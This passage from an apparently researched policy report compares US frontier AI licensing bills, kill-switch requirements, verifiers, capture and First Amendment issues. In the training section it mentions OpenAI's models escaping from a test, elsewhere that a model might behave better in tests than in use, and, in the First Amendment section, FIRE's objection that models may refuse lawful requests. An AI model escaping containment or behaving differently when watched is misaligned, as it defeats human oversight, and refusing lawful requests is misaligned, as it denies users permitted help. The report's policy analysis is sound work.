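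Anthropic's own draft would bring in a court sooner. The Next Web reported in October that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the developer could keep operating until a judge agreed. That would protect a company from an official acting on weak evidence, but a judge might need days to understand a technical threat that spreads within hours. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic had an obvious interest in stronger court protection after losing two products overnight, though that does not make its argument wrong.

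Senators from both parties were working on a further version in September. They discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This would shift some of the work to developers, who would have to justify their precautions when asked. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The negotiators planned a role for the federal courts as well (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026).

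### Training, internal use and release

A licence that covers only release may come too late for some dangers. A developer can use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it. During that time the model could escape from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July, or help build a stronger successor. MONITOR requires approval before release, whereas SAFE would have the government test a model before the company uses it internally.

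SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, limit how fast a developer's models improve or how much the developer puts into building them. The center could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This power would be broader than the FDA's over drugs. The FDA can stop a dangerous trial but does not limit how quickly a company may discover new molecules.

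Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause. A fixed waiting period leaves officials little room for favouritism because they do not decide when it ends, though they would still have to decide which models were "much stronger".

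Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Lieu's office. Developers could meet this requirement without getting permission to train or release a model. It would also make other powers more useful, since an order to stop a model achieves little if the developer cannot carry it out.

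### Who would do the testing, and who would pay?

SAFE would have the government test models itself, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on outside organisations. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license these "independent verification organisations", and each of the largest developers would have to hire one. The verifier would report at least every six months, and would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

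Under this system, officials would normally assess the verifiers, who would in turn assess the developers, so the government would not need to build a large testing staff. But a developer would choose and pay its own verifier, so it might look for a lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry. Verifiers could also lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. However, the bill would protect them from nearly all lawsuits over disasters, which removes one reason to be careful.

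The verifier would also have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would probably speed up medical research but had a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone to start an epidemic. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether it passed, because the bill gives no method for weighing the benefit against the risk.

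Developers would have to publish a summary of each assessment and a redacted copy within 30 days, with an explanation of what they had removed. BIS publishes nothing comparable about its licences. The government's copy would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so a reader who suspected that a developer had removed too much could not get the full report that way.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argued that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company. The administration is moving in a similar direction without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

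Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review body funded by the AI industry, and the administration has studied the idea. Stockbrokers already fund a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that examines them and can expel them from the business. A federal agency supervises it. An industry-funded body for AI could pay enough to recruit specialists who might otherwise work for the developers.

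The companies could influence the body they paid for, as drug companies influence the FDA's planning through their fees. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the fees in law and keeping the companies from choosing the body's leaders. The review would amount to a licence only if developers needed the body's approval to release a model.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these proposals would regulate particular AI models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues for regulating large developers as companies instead. The law would apply to firms that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, and would cover how they manage risk across all their work. Bank regulators similarly examine a bank's finances and management without approving each loan.

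This approach has practical advantages. Developers change their models often, so a regulator that approved each version would face a constant stream of applications. A company's spending is also easier to define than a model's danger. Computing power, the usual trigger for rules on models, is becoming a worse guide to that danger as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount.

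The main objection is that a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model. A small developer could also produce one cheaply, perhaps by training its model on a stronger model's answers, and the rules would not apply to the developer.

The July version of FRONTIER combines both approaches. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or begun to, must publish safety information about new models and report serious incidents. Heavier duties depend on the company's revenue and AI spending over three years:

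| Size of developer | Revenue | AI spending | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier |

A developer must meet both tests to reach a higher level. A new company that had raised $5 billion and spent it all on training, but had sold almost nothing, would be exempt from the audit and registration duties. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it.

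The threshold for computing power has a similar gap, because the department could raise it but not lower it. If developers found a way to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the spending tests protect smaller innovators from unnecessary federal rules.

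### Support, opposition and prospects

FRONTIER began as a bipartisan compromise, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when two House committees received it on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). An earlier draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June). The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), warned that Congress might remove state protections before anyone had developed the federal tests meant to replace them.

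The July version narrowed the override to three subjects: safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would still have displaced laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, as do MONITOR and SAFE. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

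SAFE is now the only one of these three bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but criticise the 18-month wait before most of its measures take effect. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, so for more than a year the government could stop models without the tests that should guide those decisions.

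The superintelligence ban appeals to people who doubt that anyone can make such systems safe. Its supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). One of them, Swante Scholz, a DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. After the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that a pause and a ban should top the Democratic agenda, but it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats agree.

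Many critics think these plans would slow American developers or protect the largest ones from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Amodei's company, Anthropic, could afford the tests more easily than a new rival. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's training, so the company's support for it is weak evidence of capture.

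In September, senators disagreed over how far a bipartisan AI safety bill should go, Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). The talks had stalled by late that month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

The Democrats' victory makes hearings and votes on stricter bills more likely, but Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and can veto any bill until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. A new licensing law will therefore probably need many Republican supporters, unless the president changes his mind.

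## Would licensing of frontier AI fail in the same ways?

If Congress passed a licensing law for AI, the officials who ran it would face many of the problems that BIS, the FCC and the FDA have had. But frontier AI differs from chips, television stations and drugs in ways that would make some failures worse and others easier to prevent. Only a handful of companies would apply, they would hold most of the evidence, and they would want to change their products every few weeks. The government would have few experts of its own and would keep some of its tests secret. Nobody could recall a model's weights after the government let a developer publish them.

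### Why drug approval is a poor template

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter modelled how a neutral FDA could favour familiar companies. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain why drug-style approval would fit frontier models badly at present, though they do not say it is impossible.

One difficulty is deciding what the regulator has approved. A drug remains the same molecule after the FDA approves it, but a developer can change how a model behaves with a little extra training, and a customer can give it new abilities by connecting it to other software. Somebody has to decide which of these changes create a new product. The same problem makes it harder to learn from accidents. Doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same pill, but an accident with one version of a model may reveal little about the next. Unreleased models are also more dangerous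 than unreleased drugs, because few people would want to steal a failed drug, while a thief could use a stolen model immediately. The regulator might therefore have to approve large training runs as well as releases.

Officials also know much less about what could go wrong with AI than with drugs. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and trials let them estimate how often it happens. Officials can name some harms from AI but cannot estimate their probability, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests missed the danger because they did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in use.

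Finally, a bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, but a model released in one country could help someone attack computers in another. Strict American licensing would therefore protect Americans less than strict drug approval does, unless other countries adopted similar minimum rules.

The table lists the conditions that Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation depends on, and the changes that could help AI meet them.

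| Condition | How drug regulation meets it | What AI licensing would need |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product | The molecule | A rule on which changes make a new model |
| Organised applicants | Companies have staff who deal with regulators | A small number of developers with similar staff |
| Tests that measure the risk | Large trials and well-known danger signs | Standard tests, improved with reports of real incidents |
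| Oversight of the testing | The FDA follows trials as they happen | Examiners with access to models and test records |
| Control of unlicensed activity | Doctors and insurers mostly avoid unapproved drugs | Data centres that report large training runs, and similar rules abroad |

Even the FDA does not fully meet all of these conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Bank supervision is much more intensive. American government agencies employed over 60,000 examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce exists for AI.

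Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and using what officials learn to design better tests. American drug regulation developed roughly this way. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not veto them in advance. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under their plan, the worst accident might happen before the government has learned enough to prevent it.

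The AI Now Institute thinks drug-style approval would work better for particular uses of AI than for general-purpose models. A hospital can check whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumours, because the program is built for that one task. Approval of such programs would be useful for patients, but it would do little about a general model that can break into computers.

### Delay

A short wait does more damage to an AI developer than to a drug company. A 60-day delay takes up about 1% of the sales life of a drug that sells for 12 years, but a third of the life of an AI product that a better model replaces after six months. Castro points out in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance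 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers also make small changes to their models almost every week. A regulator that required approval for every change would soon have a backlog.

Staff shortages would make the queue longer. Regulators struggle to recruit AI specialists because companies pay more, as von Knebel notes in a policy brief. Congress may not provide enough money even for a policy that both parties support. For example, Ball notes that Congress backed the 2022 chip controls but did not properly fund BIS to enforce them.

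A licensing office for frontier models would have far fewer applications than BIS, which handles tens of thousands a year, and unlike the FDA, it would not have to wait for clinical trials. Government testers in the United States and Britain examined Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. If officials reviewed only new models and large increases in ability, a small expert team could probably keep up.

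A deadline would stop officials from refusing a model simply by not replying. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power to delay it and explain why. The FDA's experience suggests that some reviewers would rush to finish in time, and a hurried mistake would be much more serious for an open-weight model than for one that the developer can switch off. A law could therefore allow automatic release for models that stay on the developer's own servers, but require officials to decide before anyone publishes the weights of a highly capable model.

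### Secrecy

AI licensing could easily become as secret as export control. Part of the test is already classified, and the developers hold most of the other evidence. With so few applicants, even simple statistics would be revealing. If four companies apply in a year and the government reports one refusal, reporters will quickly work out which company it was. Days after Trump signed the June executive order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments, according to De Mooy.

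Researchers and rival companies can test a model the day it goes on sale and learn a good deal about it, whereas nobody outside the government can easily track an exported chip. Such testing would expose some bad approvals but not bad refusals, because outsiders cannot test a model that officials have kept off the market.

De Mooy's remedy is to publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep the test itself classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government tells companies which encryption key lengths and computing speeds require a licence, but keeps its methods of assessment secret. De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided, and prompt public notice of any restriction. If the reviewers stopped reporting, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures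 would force Congress to decide whether to renew the system.

A developer could learn from a public threshold whether its model needs a review, but not how to pass one. Some developers would design models to fall just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips, so officials would need the power to update it.

### Inconsistency, and what small numbers hide

With few applicants there would be few precedents, and the standards would keep changing. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for releasing a model. Fixed thresholds have a different problem, because a measure such as computing power may work less well a year later, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns. Two equally dangerous models could then get different licensing decisions because one was submitted later.

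Tests of AI models are much easier to repeat than drug trials, because two teams can run the same test on identical copies of a model, while drug reviewers can never repeat a trial on identical patients. Officials could also test rival models already on sale to see whether a new one is more dangerous. Hacking is especially suited to such testing because, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues, a software flaw either exists or does not, and the model either exploits it or fails. Testers must still judge how dangerous a successful attack is, and blind second reviews could show how often they disagree.

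Approval statistics would be much less useful than repeated tests. Suppose ten established companies and ten newcomers apply for licences, and the regulator approves nine of the established companies and six of the newcomers. The gap might reflect favouritism, but it could also be luck. If the five refusals fell at random among the 20 applicants, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 30% of the time, in 4,704 of the 15,504 possible ways to choose five applicants (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.30). Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than luck.

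Small samples can also hide real bias. If a regulator gave established companies a 90% chance of approval and equally safe newcomers a 60% chance, a comparison of ten applicants from each group would show a statistically significant difference at the 0.05 level only about 15% of the time. With 30 applicants in each group, approval rates of exactly 90% and 60% would give a p-value of about 0.015, but it might take many years for frontier AI developers to submit 60 applications. Even a clear gap would not prove bias, because the newcomers' models might be less safe.

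Written reasons would be far more informative. If the regulator refused a newcomer because testers had bypassed its safeguards, but approved an established company whose safeguards had failed in the same way, those two decisions alone would justify an investigation. Where the reasons are classified, an inspector general or cleared members of Congress could compare them.

### Industry influence

Frontier AI meets three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues make regulatory capture more likely: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms control most of the resources. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which makes officials easier to influence.

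*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on how AI companies try to influence American policy. Its researchers held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts in early 2024. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting as an important method, meaning that companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider. Experts mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews. They mentioned influence over academic research in 10 and control of information, such as revealing little about training data, in 9.

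Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or no rules at all. Some thought voluntary safety commitments let companies set the agenda for later regulation. Only three discussed using regulation to limit competition, the danger Stigler's theory emphasises. One of them said AI companies were not yet trying to keep rivals out because they had not turned their models into a successful business. That explanation is weaker now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost billions of dollars.

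These interviews are useful evidence about methods, but not about how often those methods succeed. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded people working for the developers at the time. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured AI policy. Companies could also support a licence that keeps out small rivals while lobbying for a test they can easily pass.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material in public. The study did not cover private meetings, where a developer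 can present test results that nobody else has seen.

Competition among the developers may also limit their influence. If officials favour one company, its rivals have the money and expertise to object. Ball expects teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies to lobby too, seeking restrictions on AI that competes with them, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check its work. He worries more about these groups than about the developers, because technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors.

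The best protection is a regulator that can run its own tests, which would require salaries closer to the industry's. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and stricter ethics rules for officials who leave for industry. However, specialists may refuse a government job if such rules prevent them from returning to a company. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* identifies binding rules on contacts between government and industry as a lesson from tobacco, drugs and oil. The FCC's public notes of meetings are a modest example an AI regulator could copy.

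### Political leverage

The most likely failure in licensing frontier AI is probably that officials would use licences as political leverage. A licence would be worth billions of dollars, and a developer would need a new one for each major model. With so few applicants, the president would know every company by name. An official who wanted to punish a company could cite a classified test that outsiders cannot check.

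Politicians also have a special reason to care about AI models, because voters talk to them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the risk of retaliation particularly high for a product that people could use to create expressive content. Castro notes that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all the company's new models.

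Some of this pressure already exists without a licensing law. According to The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*, which cites The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Sam Altman to warn him against releasing OpenAI's next model without prior approval. Nobody has reported that Lutnick asked for a favour. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reported that David Sacks denied the restrictions on Anthropic were related to its earlier dispute and said they were about keeping people away from a "cyber weapon". These episodes show how much power officials have over developers, but they do not prove that the officials used it for political ends.

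A large developer has some protection because it can complain loudly. Thousands of businesses notice when a popular model disappears, and many of them will call their representatives. A small company with an unreleased model doesn't have this support.

Congress could reduce the danger by giving the decision to an official the president cannot easily dismiss, although recent court decisions have made that protection less secure. It could also limit the available outcomes. De Mooy suggests five: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Each would need written reasons. Congress should also require that conditions relate to safety, since the FCC's merger approvals show how easily unrelated demands can be added. A quick appeal to a court matters most, because a developer that can win within weeks has much less reason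 to pay for its licence.

Even a mild system could help a later government that wanted more control. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a hostile regime could take over a voluntary reporting system without changing its structure. Regulators should therefore collect only the information they need to judge safety.

### The First Amendment

A licensing law would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. American courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires permission before publication. Castro argues that AI models are closer to software and publishing than to drugs, so the government should punish harmful uses rather than require a license.

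Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a carefully written licensing law could survive a free-speech challenge. They expect courts to treat training algorithms, model weights and outputs differently. Training algorithms probably count as speech because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. Weights probably don't, because they instruct a machine and nobody reads them as a message. The text people produce with a model is probably protected as their own speech.

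The closest precedent is a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program that its author could not publish without an export licence. A federal trial court ruled that the program's code was speech. Later courts have also considered what software does, and have often let the government regulate that function. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of an AI model is speech.

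If a model does count as speech, a licence is what lawyers call an administrative prior restraint. According to Mark and Scher, the law would then need four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing
- prompt decisions
- review by a court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

Courts may waive these safeguards for a rule that ignores what is said and controls only the time, place or manner of saying it.

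The legal standard would also depend on what the safety tests measure. A test of whether a model can break into a computer looks like a rule about conduct, so the government would have to show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest, which should not be difficult. A test of whether the model refuses to explain how to make a biological weapon is closer to a rule about content, so the government would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary.

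The government can sometimes meet that stricter standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support limits on models that help people make biological weapons. They are less confident that it would cover the risk of losing control of AI, which a court might find too speculative.

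FIRE, a free-speech group, objects that developers who fear a regulator may make their models refuse lawful requests, and that users would never know what they had lost. Tests that cover only a few specific dangers would limit this effect. A test for political content, like the one in China's registration system, would be very hard to defend in an American court.

Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, so they have a reason to be optimistic, and no court has tested their argument. But their four safeguards would also reduce delay, inconsistency and political leverage. A law modelled on export control would be much more vulnerable, because exporters have almost no access to ordinary court review. Even a fair licensing law would not protect an official who used it to punish a critic. EFF, a digital-rights group, has argued in court that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was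 unconstitutional retaliation.

### Entrenched companies or irreversible mistakes?

Critics fear that licensing would produce a small group of approved companies that depend on the White House. Heath argues that the largest developers may prefer loose official discretion to a detailed law if they are confident of their own access. The June executive order directed officials to design the review with AI developers and mentioned no other group. Formal licensing could make that arrangement permanent.

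The cost of applying would also favour large companies. If tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2% of a developer's revenue if it earned $10 billion a year, but 40% if it earned $50 million. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests lighter duties for less capable models, free compliance software, and grants for academic and non-profit developers. These measures would help, but a newcomer with a highly capable model would still need the full review.

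Licensing might do little to make the public safer. Foreign developers would not need an American licence, and anyone could download their open-weight models. Castro expects American companies to bear the costs while determined attackers use foreign models. He would put the effort into repairing insecure software and cooperative testing.

Supporters answer that companies and politicians will influence AI policy with or without licensing. The interviews by Wei and colleagues suggest that companies may use their influence mainly to keep rules weak. In a voluntary system, they can also help write the standards and then leave when these become inconvenient. Just Security argues that such a system cannot bind a developer that does not want to be bound, which is the main job of a safety regime.

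A regulator also has the most influence before a product goes on sale, as the AI Now Institute concluded from the FDA's history. Once a drug was in use, the FDA found it harder to act. For an open-weight model, the regulator may have no useful power after release. Ball, who opposes a central regulator, accepts that users can remove the safeguards from such models, often with little computing power. But in 2025 he thought the models' benefits probably outweighed the extra risk.

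Supporters can therefore justify a review even when a disaster is unlikely. Suppose a 30-day delay costs society $200 million, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model would cause $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. A review that would catch half of such dangerous models saves $500 million on average and is worth the delay, but one that would catch only a tenth saves $100 million and is not. The result depends heavily on the quality of the tests, which is what Carpenter and Ezell doubt most.

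Some critics would still prefer a proper licensing law to the present system. The Cato Institute calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but considers informal vetting worse because it lacks the public reasons, appeals and limits that a law would provide. This argument is strong as long as the government keeps threatening developers who release models without its consent. It is harder to say whether licensing is better than leaving developers alone. The case for licensing is strongest when a company wants to publish the weights of a model that has done well on a reliable test of a dangerous ability, such as hacking, and weakest for a small update to a model that the developer can switch off.
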